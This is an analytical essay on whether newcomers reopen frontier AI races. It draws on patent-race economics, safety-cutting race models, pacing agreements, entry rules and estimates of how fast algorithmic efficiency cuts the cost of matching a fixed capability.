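# Do New Competitors Keep Reopening AI Races? Falling Costs, Open Weights, Distillation and the Record of Nuclear and Missile Technology

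## What would it mean for an AI race to be settled, and to reopen?

An AI race is a competition between developers, whether firms or states, to build the most capable artificial intelligence, in which each developer's speed depends partly on how close the others are. By late 2026 the top of the field was small. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes it as largely a contest among three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while dozens of Chinese companies build competitive models. The competition matters for safety because a developer with a close rival has a reason to skip tests that it would otherwise run. If the rivals fall away, that reason weakens and the race can look settled, but a new competitor could reopen it.

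The frontier is the highest level of AI capability that any developer has reached at a given time. For two firms, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) defines it as $A_t = \max\{A_{1t}, A_{2t}\}$. Each firm's capability $A_{it}$ is its starting level plus the sum of its past speeds, and each speed lies between zero (a pause) and one (racing at full speed). A firm that is behind can therefore improve enormously without moving the frontier.

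A fixed capability level, by contrast, stays the same while the cost of reaching it changes. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of a program that classifies photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, with 93% accuracy. Training such a program cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Almost anyone could afford one by 2021, but having it put nobody at the frontier of image recognition. The lag is the time between a leader reaching such a level and a follower reaching it. A follower is any developer behind the frontier, old or new. A newcomer has just started competing or has returned after dropping out, and an incumbent is already at or near the frontier.

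Developers train these systems by adjusting the strengths of the connections inside a large network of simple processing units until the network performs well on vast amounts of data. These strengths are called the model's weights, and whoever holds them can run the model. The main input is compute, meaning computing power and the chips and data centres that supply it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, with initial training alone taking weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

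A newcomer can avoid much of that expense by downloading an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to run and modify. Or it can use distillation, which trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Bengio and colleagues note that distillation needs a teacher that already exists, so it cannot advance the frontier by itself. It can still spread capability quickly, even from models whose weights are secret.

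### Three ways a race can settle

A race is settled when competition from rivals no longer determines how fast the leader moves. This can happen because the others cannot catch up, because they drop out, or because the leaders agree to slow down.

Three invented firms, Northgate, Ostler and Pike, are all within two months of one another in the AI race. Northgate's engineers would like six months to test each new model before they train a stronger one, but they do not get that long because Ostler would be ahead by the third month.

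Now suppose that Northgate raises ten times as much money as the other two, and that after a few years Ostler and Pike are 24 months behind with no means of closing the gap. Northgate can take its six months. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models restraint between two rival countries, uses the term "catch-up time" for the number of months the leader could halt immediately and still remain ahead. Catch-up time equals the 24-month lag only if the followers need as long to cover the ground as Northgate did. They may well need less time, because a level costs less to reach once someone has reached it. The race is settled even if Northgate continues at full speed, as long as it does so for the profits and not because of Ostler and Pike.

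In an exit, Ostler and Pike are only two months behind when their investors lose patience. Ostler starts selling applications that run on Northgate's models, and Pike keeps its researchers but stops training large models. Northgate is now alone at the frontier, although it never pulled far ahead. That will last only as long as investors stay unwilling to fund Pike, which still has the people who know how to build a frontier model and needs only the money.

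When a race is settled by agreement, no firm drops out and none is far ahead. The three firms sign a pact to advance no faster than an agreed rate. Anthropic's chief executive proposed roughly this for the real industry, under the name of pacing, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The pact has to cover speed. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, audits safety but sets no speed limit. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds that the accord does not slow the race in a model of competing labs.

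An outsider could upset the arrangement much more easily in some cases than in others. To overcome Northgate's 24-month lead, it has to catch up with a firm that may still be advancing. Under the pact, it only has to continue at its normal pace while the agreement holds the signatories back, which narrows the gap. The exit case falls somewhere between, depending on how Northgate uses its freedom.

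### A test for a reopened race

Let a fourth firm, Quill, announce a model. Three things must hold before it makes sense to say that Quill has reopened the race:

1. The race had settled, through a lead, an exit or an agreement.
2. Quill came close to the frontier.
3. The incumbents worked faster, or less carefully, because of Quill.

People tend to overlook that a race must be settled before it can reopen. While Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are still racing one another, a fourth competitor joins an existing race rather than reopening one. Its entry may make that race worse, but that claim needs separate evidence.

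Entry alone does not meet the test. In June 2026 the Chinese food-delivery company Meituan entered the model race with LongCat 2.0, trained entirely on Chinese chips, and by the end of the month the model was in the top three on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. The phone maker Xiaomi had gone from a first release in 2025 to nearly a fifth of OpenRouter's traffic within twelve months. Gul reports both cases but still describes the frontier as a contest of three firms. These findings are consistent because traffic on a marketplace reflects price and convenience as well as capability. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, adds that OpenRouter figures are misleading in any case, because most users of Anthropic's Claude probably reach it some other way.

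The incumbents' response is the hardest part to establish. When the Chinese company DeepSeek became widely known in early 2025, American technology stocks lost about $1 trillion in value, by Gul's account. That shows that investors changed their minds, but not that any laboratory changed its schedule. Likewise, Chow (2026) reports in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that Chinese advances have intensified the pressure on American rivals, but pressure counts as a response only if a laboratory cuts a test short or brings a release forward. Even a clear acceleration may have another cause. Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, and attributes this mainly to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. An incumbent that sped up that autumn might therefore have done so without a new competitor. Better evidence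 would be an internal decision, or a dated change of plan, explicitly attributed to the newcomer.

The test includes caution as well as speed because a firm can keep its release dates while quietly dropping some of its checks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives a reason to watch for this. Participants played in pairs as rival companies and chose, over at least five rounds, whether to develop their technology safely or unsafely. Whoever had made the most steps at the end gained supremacy. Falling behind pushed players towards the unsafe choice. The result applies most directly to Quill, or to an incumbent that Quill has overtaken, and less to a leader that only sees Quill approaching.

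Developers also hold unreleased models, so a comparison of public models can make a newcomer look stronger or weaker relative to its rivals than it is. In a version of Fudenberg and Koh's race where rivals can observe a firm's capabilities only after a delay, a longer delay lets the firm build a bigger lead before anyone can react.

If Quill matches the frontier of a year ago, whether the race reopens depends on how Northgate was using its lead. Suppose Northgate was 24 months ahead of everyone and Quill's arrival cuts the catch-up time to 12. If Northgate wanted only six months for testing, it can still have them, and the race has not reopened. If it had begun an 18-month pause to work on safety, it must now give up a third of the pause or risk losing first place. The race has then reopened, even though Quill has never matched the current frontier. "Close" in the test therefore has to mean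 close relative to the slack the incumbent was using. In Fudenberg and Koh's "pacing" strategy, which has the same structure, the leader advances a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up, so even a rival that is still behind helps determine how long the pause lasts.

Last year's frontier capabilities can also matter in ways that don't reopen the race on their own. If they are good enough for most customers, Quill can take revenue that Northgate needs for its next training run. Their spread is dangerous if they are good enough for a serious cyberattack, whether or not any incumbent changes pace.

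### Does a lead last?

On one view, diffusion makes every lead temporary. A given capability keeps getting cheaper (Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect), some developers publish their weights, and a leader that sells access to its model also gives rivals material for distillation. Researchers take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Just learning that something works also helps competitors. Epoch AI recounts how a small academic team came close to reproducing the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, and how several laboratories followed OpenAI's first "reasoning" model within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. A leader therefore helps its competitors advance, and Amodei (2026) concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

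Gul also argues that China has enough firms developing AI models to stay in contention even if one or two fail badly. Dozens are trying, including some from unexpected industries. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, and another developer came from food delivery. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* more bluntly treats the belief in Washington that the United States could "lock in" its advantage as hubris.

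The opposing view is that rising scale and automated research make leads last. The improvements that let a small developer reach last year's level also let the biggest spender reach a higher one, which Pilz and colleagues call the performance effect. Epoch AI considers three ways a laboratory with a tenth of the leaders' compute could respond. It could invent better methods faster than the leaders, copy their methods, or train on the outputs of their models, which is called distillation. Only faster invention could put it ahead, since copying and distillation mainly help a follower catch up. A method also narrows the gap only if it helps the poorer laboratory more than the richer one, because a tenfold gap stays tenfold when both benefit equally. Epoch AI concludes that the poorer laboratory probably cannot close the gap at the frontier, though it says that the evidence is limited and that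 a large breakthrough could overturn this conclusion.

Automation could then widen the gap further, because if AI systems do the research, whoever has more compute can run more of them. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage over China in compute at nine to one and argues that it will increasingly become an advantage in speed and manpower. Dan Wang's essay *America and China*, in the Hoover Institution's Freedom Frequency, gives a lower ratio of roughly seven to one and a lead of six to nine months.

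Both camps allow exceptions. Pilz and colleagues, whose model mostly favours large spenders, say that followers can catch up where performance hits a ceiling, as it did long ago in reading handwritten digits. Anthropic, which wants democracies to keep the lead, sketches two scenarios for 2028 in which the outcome depends on policy, and the United States could still lose its advantage by making it easier for China to catch up.

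Much of this dispute goes away once we separate how soon followers catch up from who leads next. AlphaFold 2 and the reasoning models show followers reaching a level that someone else had already reached. Compute ratios help indicate who will reach the next level first. Every new capability could spread after eight months while the same few firms stayed eight months ahead for years. People still disagree about whether that lead is long enough for the leader to slow down safely, and whether automated research will lengthen it. Even if the lag stays the same in months, it represents a larger gap in capability when progress is faster.

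Whether a race stays settled matters because it determines whether the danger comes once or repeatedly. In the baseline model of *Agreements Have a Clock*, the dangerous period ends when the first country reaches the final milestone. In an alternative version, each country's development continues to create risk until that country reaches it too. If the baseline is right, one major effort at caution might be enough. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the possibility that the winner turns its lead into a decisive advantage, which would also prevent further races. If neither happens, each newcomer can bring back the pressure to hurry, even small risks add up, and caution has to hold every time.

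## What do models of races predict when a competitor enters?

Economists were modelling races long before the AI race began. They usually studied patent races, in which several firms pay for research and the first to make the discovery takes most of the reward. In these models, a firm that falls behind may keep going or give up, depending on fairly small changes in the assumptions.

### Why a small lead can be enough

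*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) begins with two firms whose chance of making the discovery on a given day depends only on how long they have been doing research. The firm that started first so stays ahead as long as it keeps working. Research is profitable for one firm alone, but both can expect to lose money if both continue until the discovery. Under these assumptions, the later firm drops out immediately, even if it started only a day behind.

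Experience makes research more productive, so a firm that has done enough research will continue whatever its rival does. The leader reaches that point first. The follower can then no longer drive the leader out and would lose money by staying, so it would have to quit. Both firms can foresee this, so the follower has no reason to spend anything beforehand. This is true even though its chance of winning might have been nearly as good as the leader's, because it could never have become the more likely winner.

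A follower can leapfrog the leader when research has two stages, such as a preliminary invention and then a patentable design. The follower might get lucky and make the preliminary invention first, which puts it ahead and may even force the old leader out. Depending on the costs and the prize, the follower quits at the start, competes for a limited time, or keeps going unless the leader completes the first stage early.

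Secrecy has a similar effect, because a follower can catch up before the leader notices. For example, two firms might race for a patent worth 100 million dollars, with the leader one step from the finish and the follower two. In each period a firm can advance one step for 5 million or sprint two steps for 15 million, and it sees its rival's move only afterwards. If both finish in the same period, the firm that has gone further wins, and a tie gives each an even chance. A leader that always took one step would invite the follower to sprint and tie, but one that always sprinted would waste money, because the follower would quit. In equilibrium, where neither firm gains by changing its plan, both choose their moves at random. With these numbers, the leader sprints 70% of the time and the follower quits 80% of the time.

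A follower that is close enough can make the leader hurry, even though the follower usually gives up. If it were one step further back, it would certainly quit, and the leader would go at the slower, cheaper pace. A larger prize makes the leader hurry more often and lets a follower that is one step behind stay in the race when both are further from the finish. If firms can see each other's progress almost at once, any lead settles the race. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) belongs to the same line of work, which Fudenberg and Koh describe as covering preemption, leapfrogging and the discouragement of laggards.

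The simplest version assumes that a firm that stops research cannot come back, which fits AI poorly. Fudenberg and colleagues regard this assumption as harmless because a firm that pauses only falls further behind. That is true in their model, where nothing makes research cheaper while the firm is away. But a laboratory that dropped out of the AI race might return two years later and find that much of what it had failed to discover was now public.

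### Does the incumbent win the next round?

Those two firms differ only in that one has a head start. But a newcomer to an established market faces a firm that already has profits to protect, and economists disagree about how this affects the race.

Gilbert and Newbery (1982) argued that the incumbent keeps newcomers out. Suppose it earns 10 million dollars a year, and that if a newcomer invents a competing product, the two will earn 4 million each. Keeping the newcomer out is worth 6 million a year to the incumbent, while getting in is worth only 4 million to the newcomer. If research is predictable and the invention goes to whoever spends more, the incumbent will outspend the newcomer.

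Reinganum (1983) instead made the discovery uncertain. The incumbent keeps earning its 10 million until someone succeeds, so speeding up its research partly means ending its own income sooner. The newcomer has no such income to lose, so it invests more and is more likely to win if the new product would displace the old one altogether. The two papers differ because spending guarantees the discovery in Gilbert and Newbery's model but only raises the chance of it in Reinganum's. Frontier AI has some of both. It resembles Gilbert and Newbery's race to the extent that more compute reliably gives more capability, and Reinganum's to the extent that progress depends on a new method that nobody can schedule.

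In *Innovation and Industry Evolution*, Reinganum (1985) went on to study a sequence of innovations in which each winner keeps its monopoly only until the next one, when a more inventive challenger soon replaces it. Of all the models here, this comes closest to the idea that newcomers keep reopening a race. Etro's *Innovation by Leaders* reaches the opposite conclusion for markets that anyone can enter. If the incumbent can commit to research in advance, it has more incentive to invest than any outsider, and its reluctance to replace its own product disappears. Etro adds that a market with continuous leapfrogging must have some hidden barrier to entry, so frequent changes of leader would not show that entry is easy.

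Uncertainty also matters when the racers are states. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models governments that either pause completely or race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. A confident frontrunner may well choose to race if everyone knows how much capability superintelligence requires, but when nobody knows, neither side can be sure of winning.

### When racers can cut safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which the winner can cause a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing, whereas a firm in a patent race risks only wasted money. Each of $n$ teams has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. A team's score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

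A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team wins safely, it gets $1 - e$, where $e$ stands for enmity. At $e = 0$, the team does not mind who wins safely, and at $e = 1$, a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. $\mu$ measures how much capability counts compared with cutting corners. When $\mu = 1$, a team with no capability that takes no precautions ties with the most capable team taking every precaution. When $\mu = 4$, a team gains much less by cutting corners.

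The outcome also depends on what the teams know about one another. Suppose they know everything, and two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, with enmity $e = 0.5$. The stronger team can win, but it has to choose a safety level that the weaker one will not try to undercut. If it chooses 0.4, its score is $0.8 - 0.4 = 0.4$. The weaker team would have to set its own safety below 0.2 to beat that, so winning would be worth at most 0.2 to it. Letting the stronger team win is also worth $(1 - 0.5) \times 0.4 = 0.2$, so the weaker team has nothing to gain by competing. The stronger team therefore wins with a safety level of 0.4, and the risk of disaster is 60%. In general, the winner's safety is $\Delta/e$, up to a maximum of 1, where $\Delta$ is the capability gap between the top two teams.

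If a third team enters with a capability of 0.75, the gap at the top shrinks from 0.2 to 0.05, the leader's safety falls to 0.1, and the risk of disaster rises to 90%. If the newcomer's capability is 0.3 instead, nothing changes. In this version of the model, a newcomer matters only if it is closer to the leader than the existing runner-up is.

Reducing enmity lowers the risk of disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models teams that promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profit, which makes losing less bad for each team. If all the teams pledge half, and regard the donations as 40% as bad as a disaster, an enmity of 0.5 effectively falls to about 0.31. In the two-team example, that cuts the risk from 60% to 36%.

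Teams may instead know only their own capability. A team with capability $x$ then chooses safety $x/K$, up to a maximum of 1, where $K = en - e + 1$. Averaging over all the capabilities that the teams might draw gives the overall risk:

$$\text{risk} = \begin{cases} 1 - \dfrac{n\mu}{(n+1)K} & \text{if } \mu < K \\[2ex] \dfrac{K^n}{(n+1)\mu^n} & \text{if } \mu \ge K \end{cases}$$

With enmity at 0.5, $K$ is 1.5 for two teams and 3 for five. At $\mu = 1$, the risk is therefore 56% with two teams ($1 - 2/4.5$) and 72% with five ($1 - 5/18$).

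If the teams do not even know their own capability, they all choose the same safety level. Cutting it by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises a team's chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and each such win is worth $se$ more than losing. The cut also adds a risk of $\varepsilon$ in the $1/n$ of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at $s = \mu/(en)$, or at full safety if that comes to more than 1. Here are the risks of disaster for all three cases, at enmity 0.5:

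| Importance of capability | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\mu = 1$ | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| $\mu = 1$ | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| $\mu = 4$ | 2 | 0% | 4.7% | 12% |
| $\mu = 4$ | 5 | 0% | 4.0% | 27% |

Adding teams usually raises the risk. It always does so when teams have full information. When they have no information, it does so once $en$ exceeds $\mu$; below that point, all teams choose full safety, however many there are. Adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability counts for a lot, because only weak teams then cut corners and the best of five teams is seldom weak. At $\mu = 4$, the winner cuts corners more often with five teams (24% of races) than with two (14%), but only half as far on average. This exception matters little in practice, because at this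 enmity five teams are safer than two only when $\mu$ is above about 3.8, where the risk is already down to around 5%.

### What another lab does to the pace

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose how careful to be, but the model doesn't include how long the race takes. Gan models speed directly. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to spend on capability research, with safety research fixed at 5%, and tries to be early in reaching AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize against a rival by about 1.08. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them stand to gain, but each lab considers only its own loss when deciding how fast to go. Gan calls this the hazard externality.

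For a lab to accept another month of delay, the month has to reduce cumulative hazard (the monthly risk added up over the whole period) by at least

$$Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi.$$

Here $N$ is the number of labs, $r$ the monthly discount rate, $\kappa$ the strength of the contest and $\pi$ the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain. With three labs and Gan's numbers, the hurdle is 8.3% a month. If a common rule sets the same research share for every lab, no lab gains or loses a place by waiting, and the labs together take the whole hazard into account. The hurdle is then $r$, or 0.25% a month.

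In the model, three racing labs spend half their compute on capability research, get through the dangerous period in 18 months and face a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they spend 0.06% of their compute on that research, take 69 months and face a 6% risk. If only one lab adopts the common rule's pace, the other two cut their research from 50% of compute to 35%, and the risk falls only to 57%.

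The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then sets the strength of the contest so that the labs choose that speed. The model's own results are the 69 months and an estimate of how much each force contributes. The contest accounts for 65% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule, averaged over the two orders in which the forces can be removed. If the starting risk is 25% instead, the contest accounts for 44% of the difference, and the common rule cuts the risk to 3.8%. Below a starting risk of about 12%, no strength of contest reproduces the assumed speed.

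In Gan's model, more labs make the race faster. With two labs, it takes 27.7 months and carries a 53% risk. A third lab shortens it to 18 months and raises the risk to 75%, and a fourth brings these to 14.6 months and 81%. A fifth changes nothing because four labs already put all available compute into research. These figures assume that the industry's total hazard at a given research share doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each new lab instead adds its own hazard, labs may respond to more competition by doing less research, since each has a smaller chance of winning. Total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, from one lab to five.

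In Gan's model a new lab also brings its own compute. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead splits a fixed pool of resources among more firms. Each firm divides its share between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but slows the firm down. In this model, more of the pool goes to speed when there are more firms, so AI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. A start-up founded by researchers who leave an incumbent and take some of its investors with them is a bit like an entrant in this model, while a food-delivery company spending its own profits is more like Gan's newcomer.

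The model also has a critical market size, above which firms race even though they expect to be worse off when one of them succeeds. Giving each firm more resources always brings AI sooner, but whether this makes AI more or less dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. Entry by a cautious public competitor improves matters in some circumstances.

### Would publishing everything slow the race?

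In Gan's model, openness slows the labs down, which is surprising because publication is one of the main ways newcomers catch up. If every lab publishes each capability finding as soon as it makes it, all of them work from one shared frontier and no lab can get ahead, so the contest disappears. The hazard externality disappears too, because a lab's research now moves everyone's arrival date and everyone's risk in the same proportion. Each lab then weighs the danger against the benefit as the industry as a whole would, and slows to the pace of the common rule. If the contest were removed but the labs stayed on separate frontiers, they would slow almost as much, spending 0.33% of their compute on research rather than the 0.06% they spend when everything is published.

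Real releases fall short of this ideal because they usually come after a delay, and the publishing lab keeps its head start until then. At Gan's contest strength, a three-month delay multiplies that lab's odds against a rival by about 1.25. Labs also keep some research private, which again gives them a reason to hurry. Gan's model also leaves out the fact that foreign rivals can read whatever the labs publish. Open-weight releases are even further from the ideal, since developers can publish a finished model without explaining how they made it.

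### Can a newcomer's arrival slow things down?

In Gan's model, each lab chooses one research share and sticks to it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the two firms can change speed at any moment in response to each other, which makes restraint possible without a common rule. Whether they show restraint depends on how dangerous racing is. Let $\alpha$ be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, $\beta$ the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and $g$ the speed at which safety research advances, as a fraction of full development speed. If the danger is below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, the firms cannot sustain restraint by responding to each other's current position. If it is above $(1-g)\alpha$, restraint is an equilibrium, and racing regardless of what the other firm does no longer is. Between these two thresholds, the firms can either race or show restraint.

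With $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ and $g = 1/2$, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh consider a case at 0.9, where a leader with a small lead is deciding whether to slow down. If its rival will also slow down after catching up, both are better off if the leader slows down. If the rival will race regardless, slowing down is worth 0.3396 to the leader and racing is worth 0.3448, so it races. The danger is the same in both cases, so the leader's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do.

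A newcomer that catches up need not reopen the race. When pacing is the equilibrium and safety research is not too far behind, the leader waits for the newcomer and then both hold back. But each must be able to see what the other is doing. Between the two boundaries, provided the hazard never grows too large, pacing survives only if a firm's progress becomes visible soon enough. Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous. The results differ because the teams in Armstrong's model choose a safety level once and cannot respond to what they learn, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to a breach by racing.

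*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models teams that copy whichever strategy has been earning the most, instead of calculating their best move. In a short race where cutting corners makes a team 1.5 times as fast, unsafe development spreads unless its chance of ending in disaster is above 78%, although everyone would be better off developing safely once that chance exceeds 33%. Adding teams widens the range between these two thresholds, because it takes only one unsafe team to beat the safe ones.

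Experiments give some support to the idea that one competitor's unsafe choices encourage another's. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, players were much more likely to choose the unsafe option when their opponent had just done so. There is less support for the idea that the number of competitors has a simple effect. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had language models play similar races with three to five players, and the results varied by model and did not move steadily in one direction as the group grew. That paper's findings are exploratory.

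### When does a newcomer enter?

Most of the models of AI races above cannot be used to predict whether a competitor will enter, because they fix the number of racers before the race starts. The models by Armstrong and colleagues, Gan, and Han and colleagues can be used to compare a race of three with a race of four, which shows how a fourth lab would change the race but not why it would enter. Fudenberg and Koh's model has two firms throughout. The patent models are more useful for this question. In the model by Fudenberg and colleagues, a follower chooses whether to stay in the race, and stays if the value of catching up exceeds the cost.

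A simple entry rule follows from this. A newcomer enters when

$$pV > C,$$

where $p$ is its chance of winning, $V$ the prize and $C$ the cost of catching up far enough to compete. Gan's contest gives a rough way to put numbers on $p$, although Gan does not use it for this. Suppose that three incumbents will arrive together and that the prize is 100 billion dollars. A newcomer that will arrive $L$ months after them wins with probability $e^{-\kappa L}/(3 + e^{-\kappa L})$, where $\kappa$ is 0.075.

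| Months behind the incumbents | Chance of winning | Most that entry is worth (billions of dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25 |
| 6 | 18% | 18 |
| 12 | 12% | 12 |
| 24 | 5% | 5 |

Suppose Quill, the invented newcomer from earlier, is on course to arrive 12 months late. It stays out if catching up costs 16 billion, but enters if the cost halves to 8 billion. Now suppose that while the cost was halving, the incumbents used their own AI to speed up their research, so Quill is on course to arrive 24 months late. Entry is then worth only 5 billion, and Quill stays out. A lower cost brings in a newcomer only if its chance of winning falls more slowly than the cost. A larger prize can offset the delay. If the prize doubled to 200 billion, Quill would enter even at 24 months, because a 5% chance of winning would be worth about 10 billion, more than the 8 billion cost.

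An entrant estimating its chance of winning has to account for how the incumbents will react. In the step race above, catching up costs 15 million dollars and earns a tie worth 50 million, so it is worthwhile if the leader doesn't react. If the leader sprints 70% of the time, the follower's expected gain drops to 15 million, which only covers the cost.

Falling costs can also be a reason to wait. If the price of catching up will halve again next year, a newcomer that enters now pays twice what it would pay then. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan tries to explain why the United States and China are speeding up even though, under standard investment theory, an outcome this uncertain is a reason to delay. Tan models the race as a preemption game, in which a side that waits risks letting the other move first.

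The rule can also determine the number of labs, which Gan's model takes as given. Suppose a newcomer could catch up with the three incumbents for 30 billion dollars. Its 25% chance of winning would be too small to justify the cost, so it would stay out. If the cost were 24 billion, it would enter, and in Gan's model the race would shorten from 18 months to 14.6. A fifth lab would have a 20% chance of winning and would stay out until the cost fell below 20 billion.

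The same reasoning complicates the case for openness, because publishing findings lowers $C$ and so attracts more labs. In Gan's model, the extra labs would do no harm if every lab published everything immediately, since labs that share a frontier settle on the same pace regardless of their number. But labs actually delay their releases and publish only part of what they find, so some of the competition remains, and each new lab can intensify it.

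The prediction depends on which prize the newcomer is after. A firm that only wants customers who are satisfied with last year's capability might spend $1 billion for an even chance at a market worth $3 billion. It should enter, and so should several similar firms, even though none of them would come near the frontier. To reopen the race, Quill would have to spend far more to get close to the frontier.

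## Why does a given capability get cheaper while the frontier gets more expensive?

In the entry rule, a newcomer weighs its chance at the prize against $C$, the cost of catching up, which depends on what it wants to match. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later, as Pilz and colleagues recount, the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. But by 2023 OpenAI had reportedly spent up to $100 million on training GPT-4. The cost of matching GPT-3 had fallen sharply, while the cost of matching the leader had risen more than 20-fold.

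### Where the savings come from

Training gets cheaper partly because chips improve. The computation that machine-learning chips provide per dollar has doubled about every two years, or grown roughly 1.4-fold a year. Researchers also find better algorithms, meaning network designs and training procedures that learn more from the same amount of computation. And they assemble better data, for instance by filtering junk out of web text. People in the field often call the improvements in algorithms and data "algorithmic progress", which is a little misleading, since much of it may come from data.

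A developer pays to train a model once, but pays to run it every time somebody asks it a question. Smaller models that do the same job reduce the cost of running it, and so do programs that make better use of the chips. Chips can also improve more for this purpose than their raw speed does, because running a model depends on memory and on the connections between chips. In Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Jason Li estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity for running AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of raw computing power could therefore support about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year before.

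If training a model to some fixed capability level costs $C_0$ today, and the cost falls by the same factor $g$ every year, then after $t$ years it costs

$$C_t = \frac{C_0}{g^t}.$$

Gains from better chips and better methods multiply. If each year chips give 1.4 times as much computation per dollar and better methods cut the computation needed to a third, $g$ is about 4.2. A $100 million training run would then cost $24 million after one year and less than $6 million after two.

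Researchers often combine a developer's chips and its methods into one number, effective compute:

$$\text{effective compute} = \text{physical compute} \times \text{gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year}.$$

A laboratory that doubles its physical compute and adopts methods three times as efficient has six times as much effective compute as before. It would have needed six times the physical compute to train an equally good model using the old methods.

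### How fast do training methods improve?

The simplest way to estimate how fast a given capability's training compute falls is to pick a capability level and compare the compute used by the models that reached it. But few models have the same capability level, and developers often keep their compute secret, so an estimated trend may be based on only a few data points. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. If that rate held for a year, the gain would be $5^{12}$, or about 244 million-fold. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who gives this example in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, doubts that the fivefold difference reflects real progress in methods.

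The alternative is to fit a statistical model to many results at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, using over 200 test results from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed for a given score had halved every eight to nine months, a gain of between 2.5-fold and 2.8-fold a year. They also estimated how much of the improvement in models came from more compute and how much from better methods, averaging over the orders in which one could add the two. They attributed 60 to 95% of the improvement to more compute, even though methods improved very quickly over the period.

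This approach has its own weakness, because the statistical model assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any one time. Some have better methods, and those laboratories may also have more compute. Parker Whitfill argued that correcting for this could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times slower. Ho, whose own paper used this approach, calls Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

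Ho compares the 2024 result with three from 2025: one by Scher, one by Ho with other co-authors, and one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker.

| Estimate | Yearly gain in training efficiency | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Scher, 2025 | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |
| Ho and co-authors, 2025 | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
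| Anson Ho's overall guess, 2026 | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

Scher's range and the last row's are 80% ranges, and the others are 95% ranges. The 2024 range is wider than the one in the original paper because Ho recalculated it with newer data.

The estimates from 2024 and 2025 mostly measure pre-training, the first stage, in which a language model learns to predict text. They leave out much of the gain from later stages, such as training a model to reason through a problem before it answers. Ho intends his 10-fold guess to cover those stages too, though he says it is not a firm figure. As a rough check, he compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a later open-weight model from OpenAI that used the same amount of training compute and does far better on a broad test of knowledge. That comparison suggests a gain of 2-fold to 5-fold a year.

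### Data, algorithms or sheer scale?

If efficiency improved 10-fold every year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Their designs do differ, but Ho doesn't see how the differences could account for a factor of a million. He suggests that much of the gain came from better data, and that some design improvements save more compute as training runs get bigger.

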